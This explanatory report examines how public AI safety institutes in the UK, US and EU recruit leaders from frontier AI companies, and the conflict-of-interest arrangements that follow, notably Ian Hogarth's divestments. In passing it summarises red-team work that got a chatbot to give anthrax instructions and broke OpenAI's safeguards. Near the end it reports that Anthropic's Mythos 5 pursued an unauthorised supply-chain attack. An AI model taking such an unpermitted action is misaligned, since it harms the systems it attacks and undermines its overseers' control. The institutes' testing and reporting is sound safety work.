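# Recruiting AI leaders from industry to run public safety institutions

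## What public AI safety bodies do, and what their leaders need

Public AI safety bodies are government organisations that test advanced AI models, study the harm they could do, and either advise ministers or enforce rules on the companies that build them. Governments began setting up these bodies in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The main ones in Europe and the United States are the AI Security Institute in London (the UK institute), a small centre in the US Department of Commerce (the US centre) and the AI Office of the European Commission.

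All three have the same trouble finding leaders. The models they examine come from a handful of frontier companies (those that build the most capable systems), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people with experience building such models work for those companies. A government that wants one of them in charge has to hire from the companies it means to examine, and then deal with the new official's shares, friendships and prospects of future work.

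### The three bodies and their powers

The UK institute spends much of its effort testing what harm a determined user could do with a model. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature from May 2026, describes four of its experts trying to extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. Direct questions failed, but after thousands of automated prompts the chatbot produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same red team (a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses) got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute reports its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault.

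The AI Security Institute also briefs the prime minister. Its two directors signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 30 November. They told Burnham there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* then promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

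None of this work rests on legal power over companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute is not a regulator and has relied on voluntary cooperation and its access to talent. According to the report, such cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that anything will happen when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

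The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute later that year. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Our fourth progress report*. Ten days later, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, tied the management of AI risks to national security in a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when Burnham abolished that department on his first day in office. It then moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it more specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

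The US centre does similar work on a smaller scale. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Its scientists examine unreleased models from the large American developers. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, they study, among other things, whether hostile actors could use a model to help develop chemical or biological weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also lists testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks among the centre's duties. No statute sets out these duties, and neither the companies nor the rest of the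 federal government is legally required to act on the centre's findings.

The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024. The office enforces the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The Act allows the Commission, acting through the office, to demand documents from a company, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

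### Money and staff

Published totals for the UK institute differ because they cover different periods. In September 2026, the Indian business daily Mint reported a £240 million government grant made in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. These figures are consistent if the grant covers between three and four years, a normal span for a British spending settlement. The New York Times feature put government backing at £360 million, which appears to be the total committed since 2023. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million in October 2026, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the chancellor included it in that month's Budget. Reports of the Budget do not give the number of years the new money covers, so it cannot be added directly to the annual £66 million.

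FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the US centre's funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Transformer counts about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan. As a result, published comparisons with the British budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* repeated the ABC ratio on 30 November, apparently without counting the new British money. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give the US centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

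The UK's AI Security Institute claims over 100 technical staff on its website, while the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute had more than three times the staff of the US centre, which suggests the centre has about thirty people. The Commission counted more than 125 staff at the AI Office in 2025, but many of them are lawyers, policy officials and managers of research programmes, so far fewer can test a model. The office's costs are part of the Commission's wider budget, and no single figure is easily comparable with the budgets of the other two bodies.

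### Who does what at the top

A chair sets direction, speaks for the body in public and uses personal standing to gain access and attract recruits, but does not run it from day to day. Ian Hogarth, an AI investor, has chaired the UK institute since it was a taskforce. A director runs the organisation, which includes managing the budget, hiring staff, making agreements with companies and answering to ministers and Parliament. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell share the title at the UK institute. The technical lead, who may be called chief scientist, research director or chief technology officer, decides what to test and how, and interprets the results. An outside adviser counsels a minister or a president, usually has few or no staff, and often keeps other work.

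One person can hold two of these posts. Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of the UK institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she moved from those full-time roles to become vice-chair, which she combines with advising the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

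Experience of building advanced models matters most for the chief scientist. If testers ask a model for help with a pathogen and get nothing useful, either the model lacks the knowledge or the testers failed to draw it out, and the two possibilities call for opposite advice to a minister. Someone who has trained such models is far more likely to work out which is true, and to notice when a company leaves something awkward out of its account of its own tests. A director can rely on a good chief scientist for that judgement, but cannot easily rely on someone else to get money out of a finance ministry or to hire quickly under civil service rules.

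There is a case for putting the technical expert at the top. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, an online post about an early proposal for a British public laboratory called Sentinel, makes it a requirement that the leader be someone like the head of a frontier company, with freedom to recruit top technical people. The post says the laboratory would probably fail without such a leader. But Sentinel was meant to work at the cutting edge of AI, with a budget benchmarked against DeepMind's, and a body that mainly tests other people's models can manage with less technical expertise at the top.

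Comparing the US and UK bodies also suggests that a safety institution with excellent scientists still needs someone the rest of government will listen to. Transformer describes the US centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Even so, the centre had little influence in 2026 when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Transformer says the UK institute has more influence within its own government, and points to its working links with other agencies and to staff such as Leung, whom the prime minister listened to. The two countries also differ in funding and politics, so the comparison proves little by itself.

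### Why so few people qualify

Building a frontier model takes computing power and money that almost no university or government has. The Sentinel proposal put DeepMind's annual budget before its merger with Google's other AI research group at about £1 billion, mostly for salaries and computing. As a result, few people have made the major decisions in such a project and seen some of them go wrong. Nearly all of these people learned the work at a company.

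The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the UK institute's November letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Anthropic's models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An expert who left a frontier company two years ago has not seen that change from the inside. The most useful candidates are therefore those who left very recently, but they are also likely to have the closest ties to a company under test.

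Pay further reduces the number of candidates, since frontier companies offer far more than governments do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted a centre that could attract them for "tours of duty", limited periods of service before they return to industry.

The shortage is less severe below the leadership level. The UK institute has drawn staff from universities and the intelligence agencies as well as from technology companies. Xander Davies, the leader of its red team, was 25 when the New York Times visited, and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. People can learn to attack a model without having built one, but learning to direct a research programme on frontier models is much harder outside a company.

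### The vocabulary of conflicts

In a hypothetical case, a researcher leaves Anthropic to become chief scientist of a public testing body. Much of her pay came as equity (shares, or rights to shares). Some of it has not yet vested, meaning she does not yet own it and will usually lose it by leaving.

If she keeps her vested shares and then grades an Anthropic model, she has a *conflict of interest*, which is a private interest that could influence, or reasonably appear to influence, how she carries out a public duty. She has this conflict even if she does nothing wrong. She could remove it through *divestment*, which means selling the shares before she starts. Another option is *recusal*, which means keeping the shares but staying out of decisions such as what to publish about Anthropic's model. At a body that tests only a few companies, recusal from one of them removes a large part of the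 job. A *waiver* is official permission to take part in a matter despite a financial interest in it. An ethics official might grant her one if she only had a small stake left in a fund that holds some Google shares.

A *cooling-off period* bars an official from certain jobs, contacts or subjects for a time after she leaves. For instance, she might have to wait two years before lobbying her old colleagues for a new employer. The *revolving door* is the movement of people in both directions between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Her move from Anthropic to a public body is one example, and a return to Anthropic would be another. *Regulatory capture* means that a public body has come to serve the industry instead of the public. A well-known American example is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling and where some inspectors accepted gifts from oil companies.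 The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Capture can also happen without gifts or job changes, for example when officials hear only the industry's side of technical questions for years.

### Independent of whom?

A testing body can be independent of AI companies, of ministers, and of the need for companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. It may have one kind of independence and lack the others.

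The rules on leaders' shares and later jobs protect a safety body's independence from companies, but the body can also come to depend on what companies give it. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the UK institute, will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Independence from ministers means being free to reach and publish a finding even when the government would prefer a different one. Elected politicians must still have some control, and the Commons committee argued that a government answerable to Parliament must decide how much risk is acceptable. Moving into the prime minister's office brought the UK institute closer to both power and politics. The problem is more acute in the United States, because the centre there has stopped publishing its assessments and, as ABC News reported in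 November 2026, the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

Because the UK institute depends on voluntary access, companies can withhold models from it, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. That April the institute had been the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In September de Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the new version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to American organisations, but that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month Politico reported the apparent reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the British testers until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's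 new AI models*. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

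On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, and that the announcement did not list all the models under test. Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which the reported White House request did not cover. Access had resumed in some form, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the British testers had received the models at the centre of the dispute. Narayan conceded that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

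A better-paid director with no shares could not have prevented the interruption. A British law might not have either, because most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms, which the Commons committee described as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Even the AI Office's powers depend largely on a company wanting to sell in Europe, so the office has little power over a model that its maker offers only to American organisations.

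In his letter, de Zoete said the institute owed its access to its "trusted relationships" with developers. Former insiders are well placed to build such relationships, which is another reason to recruit them. But a testing body that depends on developers' goodwill for access has a motive to go easy on them, whoever leads it.

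## Ian Hogarth, the AI investor who chaired the UK taskforce

The UK institute's first chair was an investor who owned shares in companies within its remit. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute. ("Foundation model" means a general-purpose AI model.) Hogarth had co-founded Songkick, a concert service, and then Plural, a venture capital firm. He had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* He had also co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018 and recently published an opinion piece on the dangers of AI.

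According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce had an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which another venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, led during the pandemic. They promised Hogarth the same freedom to make decisions quickly, and said they wanted his commercial experience and connections across the AI sector.

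Hogarth gave peers a blunter reason for bringing in outsiders that September. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he recalled finding one person in the department with a background in machine learning, a special adviser who had dropped out of a PhD. He thought the companies were in earnest about assessing the safety of their own models, but he did not want the state to rely on firms "marking their own homework". Researchers who could do the assessments for the state were being offered ten times a government salary to stay where they were. Even so, Hogarth had ten people with frontier experience within eleven weeks.

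The post was unpaid, and Hogarth did it alongside his job at Plural. Only someone already well off could accept such terms. The arrangement also had a drawback for the government, because the taskforce's chair was still running a fund that invests in technology companies.

### What he sold and what he kept

At the start, Hogarth met with Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They went through every investment he had made and decided which fell within the taskforce's scope. This led to a signed agreement, which DSIT later summarised in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

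Its first requirement barred Hogarth from holding investments directly related to the taskforce's work, which covered companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. Four of his holdings were covered: Anthropic; Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Conjecture, an AI safety start-up; and Lakera, which sells security tools for AI systems. He divested his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also gave up a stake in Faculty, a British AI consultancy, although DSIT had judged it out of scope. The department gives no reason for this, but it later asked Matt Clifford, another investor who advised the government on AI, to sell his Faculty shares too, so officials probably saw a particular problem with that company.

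In an unusual arrangement, Hogarth sold these shares for what they were worth in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value on the day of sale. Shares in private companies can take months to sell, and without this rule he would have had a financial interest in Anthropic's success during that time.

Hogarth's stake in Stability AI was handled differently. He kept a shareholding but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. The department has not published how this works. He might, for example, have promised the proceeds to a charity or signed them over to someone else. These would not be equally good, because a person who chooses where the money goes may still care how much there is.

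The agreement also required Hogarth to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and barred him from passing non-public information from the job to his outside interests. The published summary contains no general duty to stand aside when the institute tests a company or reports on it. He has no financial reason to stand aside if he has no stake in any company under test, so the agreement depends heavily on how the department defined "scope".

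The restriction on Hogarth's investments was fairly narrow. He could keep every investment that the department judged unrelated to the institute's work, and the declaration does not list them. In February 2025 he was still a general partner at Plural, helping to run the fund, as well as chair of the quantum computing company Phasecraft and a director of several other firms. These included Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for data centres. Neither builds frontier models, but both could gain if AI spreads quickly.

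For Clifford's job as the prime minister's AI opportunities adviser, the department used a much wider definition. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* puts AI applications, computing infrastructure and even digital skills training in scope. Unitary and Oriole would probably have qualified under that wording. Clifford's brief was also to promote AI across the economy, which gave him influence over many more kinds of business than a body testing frontier models has. He could keep most of what he held in the areas in scope, but he could not make new investments or change the size of his holdings without the permanent secretary's written consent. Hogarth, by contrast, sold a few holdings outright and was free to manage the rest as he chose.

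Plural was harder to deal with than Hogarth's shares because he worked there. He agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to take no direct economic interest in such companies. He could still be a passive minority investor in a fund that held stakes in them. Plural could still invest in an AI developer while he was chair, provided that his partners made the decision. This arrangement depends a good deal on trust, because outsiders can't easily check what a partner says to colleagues he sees every week. Those colleagues may also infer from his withdrawal from a discussion that the institute is interested in the company.

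### The Anthropic shares

Under the agreement, nothing Hogarth did as chair could change his proceeds from selling his Anthropic shares. The real figures are private, but if the shares were worth £1 million in June 2023 and £3 million when he found a buyer, he would receive £1 million, keeping any gains from before he took the job but not the £2 million that came afterwards. If the shares had instead fallen to £500,000, the wording would still entitle him to £1 million, provided someone would pay it.

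The difference could well have been large. In September 2023 Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) mentions the deal in a footnote. Two weeks before the announcement, Hogarth had told peers that divesting was "reasonably expensive", and that there was some lunacy in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable investments to do it.

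The £2 million in the example goes to whoever bought the shares at the old price. This hardly matters for the chair's independence if the buyer was Anthropic or a stranger, but a friend or business partner would have received a very good bargain because of Hogarth's public appointment. DSIT does not name the buyers or give the dates of sale, so readers of the declaration cannot rule out a sale to a friend or business partner. Nothing suggests that one happened, and stating the type of buyer would settle the question.

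The sale did remove a serious conflict. In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It is hard to say which result a shareholder would have wanted. Evidence of danger might bring regulation, but it is also evidence that the model is powerful, which customers and investors may like. A chair with shares would have faced suspicion whatever the institute found. A waiver like the one that let David Sacks keep some holdings while advising the White House would not have removed that suspicion.

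Selling shares does not change a person's beliefs or sympathies. Hogarth told the Lords committee that AI was more underhyped than overhyped, because people are bad at thinking about exponential growth. That belief could lead someone both to buy Anthropic shares and to accept a job guarding against what Anthropic builds. He spoke warmly of the people running the leading companies, counting Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the "very brilliant academics" who had left universities for industry. In the same answer, he said that letting those companies assess themselves was "not a tenable situation". His sympathy evidently did not stop him from wanting independent tests, though a less sympathetic chair might also have asked for legal powers.

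Future business is a more practical worry. A venture investor depends partly on the goodwill of others in the industry. Plural's companies may want to buy from a frontier company, sell to it or be acquired by it, and Hogarth will presumably be investing long after he stops being chair. The published summary of his agreement does not bar him from buying Anthropic shares again once he leaves. Clifford's agreement kept him out of his own firm's investment decisions for ten weeks after his appointment ended, which helps, but is a short time in venture capital. Munby (2023) wrote in a letter to the committee that the government's standard business appointment rules, which govern the jobs officials take after leaving, would apply to Hogarth. Divestment has no bearing on such jobs. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Clifford joined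 Anthropic in September 2026.

Hogarth was also easier to recruit than most of the people governments want to hire. He owned his shares outright, so he had no unvested equity to lose, and he kept his existing job.

### Sixteen months without a public list

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told Hogarth at the hearing that publishing the details would protect him as much as anybody. He said he welcomed scrutiny but wanted to wait until the sales were complete, because commercial companies were involved. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who was on the same panel, told the committee that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth had invested in Stability AI, but the public could not have learned this from an official source during the session because the department had not yet published a list of his holdings.

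Stowell wrote to the department ten days later. Munby replied in October that the signed statement was commercially sensitive and would stay private. She said she had examined Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings in detail and was "putting in place" measures for each, so the work was still unfinished four months after he started. She also promised regular checks as the taskforce's programme changed. These checks matter because a company can become relevant to the institute's work when the institute takes up a new subject or the company starts building something new. The department has not published the results.

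The committee discussed the matter with Munby in private and was reassured by how seriously officials took it. Its report, published in February 2024, found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy. Members objected that the government had set no deadline for confirming that the measures were complete and had given too little information about what they were. The committee wanted a public statement within six months of any appointment to a senior AI post.

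The government did not agree to this. In its formal response in April, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), said that people joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, and that the department dealt with these through a process the permanent secretary had agreed. Stowell replied that protection against regulatory capture needed "to go beyond declaring interests", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*. She warned that even an unfounded perception of closeness between officials and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

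DSIT published the declaration on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after the appointment and ten months after the deadline the committee had proposed. Commercial confidentiality explains some of the delay, since a private company may not want its shareholders' dealings made public during a sale. But it does not explain why the department did not describe the pricing rule or the Plural recusal in 2023. Both reflect well on Hogarth, and publishing them would have answered many of the questions.

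### The case against the advisers

Critics also scrutinised the taskforce's advisers. In September 2023 the taskforce announced a seven-member external advisory board, and Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* lists the members. The following month The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published an investigation of three board members, Clifford, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and of David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who advised on the research programme. It called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest".

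Some of the ties were to companies. DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the firm Clifford co-founded. Bengio's institute in Montreal, Mila, had received about $10 million in Google grants that started between 2016 and 2022. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the investigators could not establish whether he still had a financial interest in it.

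Other ties were to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders connected with the movement. Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known grantmaker, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. At the time, he also worked for OpenAI and shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director.

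The Citizens argued that these connections explained why the taskforce focused on distant catastrophes instead of present harms such as biased algorithms and election disinformation. On this view, large technology companies benefit because attention moves away from the damage they already do and new rules keep smaller rivals out. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, made a related argument to the Lords committee, warning against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk. The firm had its own reasons to oppose such rules, since it invests in start-ups that would have to follow them.

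These ties differ in kind. Christiano's possible stake in OpenAI was an ordinary financial conflict that a sale could have resolved. The department should have answered the question about it, but did not respond when asked, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Hassabis invested in Clifford's firm, which gave Clifford no share in DeepMind, so the concern there is that Clifford might feel grateful or want further funding. A research grant from a charity gives its recipient no stake in any AI company. The Citizens documented many connections but no decision that any of them had changed. Its account also left out most of the board, which included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. These officials had their own professional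 reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The charge of a shared outlook is harder to dismiss. Baroness Harding raised it with Hogarth at the September hearing without mentioning anyone's money. She said the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that the taskforce seemed to be hiring from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience because he was eleven weeks into the job. He pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP on the board, and promised further members. He said security came first because officials were hearing of potentially serious increases in risk, and because a new organisation that tries to do everything at once tends to achieve nothing.

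That was a reasonable answer about timing, but it did not address who had chosen the order of priorities. In its April 2024 response, the government went a little further, reporting partnerships with ethicists and social researchers and plans to appoint more experts on AI's effects on society. It did not change the conflict rules, which could not have helped with Harding's objection anyway, because advisers who own no shares may still agree with one another too much.

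### Whether he is still chair

Hogarth probably still chairs the AI Security Institute, although the last of the three consecutive terms listed by DSIT ended on 9 December 2025. The institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. Two months later, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the arrival of de Zoete and Burnikell and the departure of the interim director, but did not mention a new chair.

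His interests have changed since the first agreement. Plural moved its headquarters from London to Estonia in a restructuring in February 2025, according to City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. Hogarth and his co-founder Taavet Hinrikus had each controlled 20% of the British management company, which now belongs entirely to a new Estonian parent. Plural said the change was for efficiency and that its British operations would continue. The move does not by itself create a conflict with the institute's work, but it makes the published declaration less informative about what he owns. DSIT last updated the declaration on 24 February 2025, to record his reappointment, and it lists his directorship of the British company but does not mention the Estonian parent.

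Hogarth's declaration, read with Clifford's, also shows how closely connected people in this field are. By February 2025 Clifford, who sat on the institute's advisory board, had money in Plural's fund and in Phasecraft, the company Hogarth chairs. Neither investment broke the published terms of either man's agreement. Under both agreements, DSIT's permanent secretary was to judge such matters as they arose, but that post ended with the department in July 2026.

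## Researchers who left OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the UK institute

Hogarth could chair the institute without leaving his firm, but Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, two of its best-known technical recruits, had to resign from frontier companies. Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 and worked full time for the British government for almost three years. Irving left Google DeepMind that December, started at the institute the following April and stayed a little over two years. Neither went straight back to an AI company.

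Leung, a governance specialist, helped found and lead GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, and wrote her doctorate on governing AI. She joined OpenAI in 2021 as a policy adviser and rose to governance lead (UKTN, 2025). Irving is a machine-learning researcher who spent eight years in industry, working at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks and then leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge answers too hard to check alone. Of the two, only Irving had the model-building experience that a chief scientist needs, and he eventually got that title. Leung became chief technology officer in May 2024, responsible for hiring researchers and overseeing the tests.

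### Why they joined

Billy Perrigo, who profiled Leung for TIME in 2024, wrote that she took "a big pay cut". She told him it was worth it for the chance to shape how AI is governed. She said decisions about that should rest with "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", outside the companies that develop the models. Her argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if OpenAI's safety work were excellent.

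In *Why I joined AISI*, published in October 2024, Irving gave two main reasons for joining the institute (AISI). He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so society needed ways to gain time. He also thought he could do more good in technical work close to policy, because it was even shorter of senior people than safety research in companies. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him to take the job.

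A third, more personal reason was that safety work inside a company makes models safer but also speeds up AI as a whole. Irving believed this tradeoff was often worth making, but he found it uncomfortable day to day and was relieved to leave it behind. He told Perrigo that even companies wanting to put safety before economic pressures "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

In his post, he comes closest to discussing money when he remarks that the food is "acceptable" and that there are more important things than free lunch. His DeepMind salary is not public, but he very probably took a large pay cut too. The New York Times feature carried by The Indian Express reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages. Neither he nor Leung mentions shares in a former employer in these accounts. Research staff had to declare their interests to the department,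 but it is unclear from the accounts what, if anything, either of them had to sell.

Irving's post ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, and Leung was speaking as an official with vacancies to fill. That is no reason to think them insincere, but recruiters tend to leave out their doubts. People who turned the institute down did not have recruitment as a reason to publish their doubts.

### What the recruiters offered

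In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of building the taskforce. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. He admitted that companies also offered more prestige and more opportunity to learn.

He treated hiring as urgent and published a running total of the team's years of frontier AI experience. When he arrived, the total was three years, all from Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only specialist. Eleven weeks later it was over 50, according to the UK government's first progress report. It reached 150 by the end of October and 168 by January. The measure showed momentum well and rewarded hiring senior people, but it didn't account for whether they would stay. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May, and wanted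 50 to 60 by the end of that year. It gives no figure for how long an appointment takes. Irving's four months between jobs are no guide, because he spent them travelling with his family, wandering around London and working on mathematics.

Senior recruits got a good deal of say over their own work. While Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do at the institute if others were already testing models. Someone answered, "What do you think?" and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. Shortly after he joined, the institute set up a team to work on one of his main interests, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

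Recruiters could also offer access to the prime minister's office. The institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In his first few days, Irving checked the technical wording of the commitments companies would make at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. He then went to Seoul with the British delegation.

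Each well-known recruit also made the next one easier to get. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recalled a candidate telling him in July 2023 that he might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". In the same report, he announced that Irving was joining and invited researchers who would love to work with him to apply. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that industry researchers there had also been urging their contacts to join without his knowing. AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced plans for a San Francisco office, which would let the institute hire people who did not want to move to London.

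### A company job and an institute job compared

Companies have far more computing power than the AI Security Institute. The institute advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing, but that is the value of national programmes it shares with other users. In *Reflections on AISI*, the post he wrote on leaving in 2026, Irving accepted that some work goes most smoothly inside a company. His examples were full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) and research that needs complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. He had once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do was of this kind, but he now called that "a bad take", formed with his "AI lab blinders on".

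A company researcher can study the employer's next model while it is still in training, whereas the institute gets models later and sees less of them. In 2023 the government asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and the companies refused. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials later admitted privately that asking had been a mistake. The two sides agreed to run the tests on the companies' own computers, and the companies promised not to log them. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

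In return, the institute's staff can compare unreleased models from rival companies, which an employee of one company normally cannot do. It is less clear how much they learn about how companies build those models. The institute claims "privileged access" to development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Some companies probably share some of this information with some teams. The interruption to access in the autumn of 2026 followed an earlier one that June. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, describe how American export controls on two Anthropic models cut off British users, including the institute. The restriction lasted three weeks.

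Neither the companies nor the institute clearly offers researchers more freedom to publish. Companies protect commercial secrets, and the institute often withholds its test results, citing security and the companies' intellectual property. But its researchers present papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute also published an analysis of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on). Publication must have been uncomfortable for both the institute and Anthropic, whose goodwill the institute needs.

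Influence is the strongest part of the government's offer. In June 2026 Irving told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, that at the institute, unlike at OpenAI or DeepMind, he had been able to work closely with policymakers and with national security officials, whose knowledge is essential for judging some risks. He also said that foreign governments paid more attention to research by independent groups when the institute presented it alongside its own.

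A safety researcher in a company can help change a model directly, while the institute can only recommend changes. In 2025, TIME judged that the institute had not yet shown that its tests made AI safer, and Irving conceded that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, which he said was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". By the time of the Reed interview, he believed the institute had strengthened the companies' safeguards. This is plausible because its testers report faults to the companies, but Irving was judging his own colleagues' work.

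Leung gained more direct influence over British policy than any company job could have given her. From August 2025 she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting to him and to the science secretary and dividing her time between No. 10 and the institute, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. This left the institute with a part-time chief technology officer. Her new brief also included economic growth, and the AI minister later credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. No one has shown that she had a private interest in this, but she was helping No. 10 attract the AI industry while helping the institute test that industry's products.

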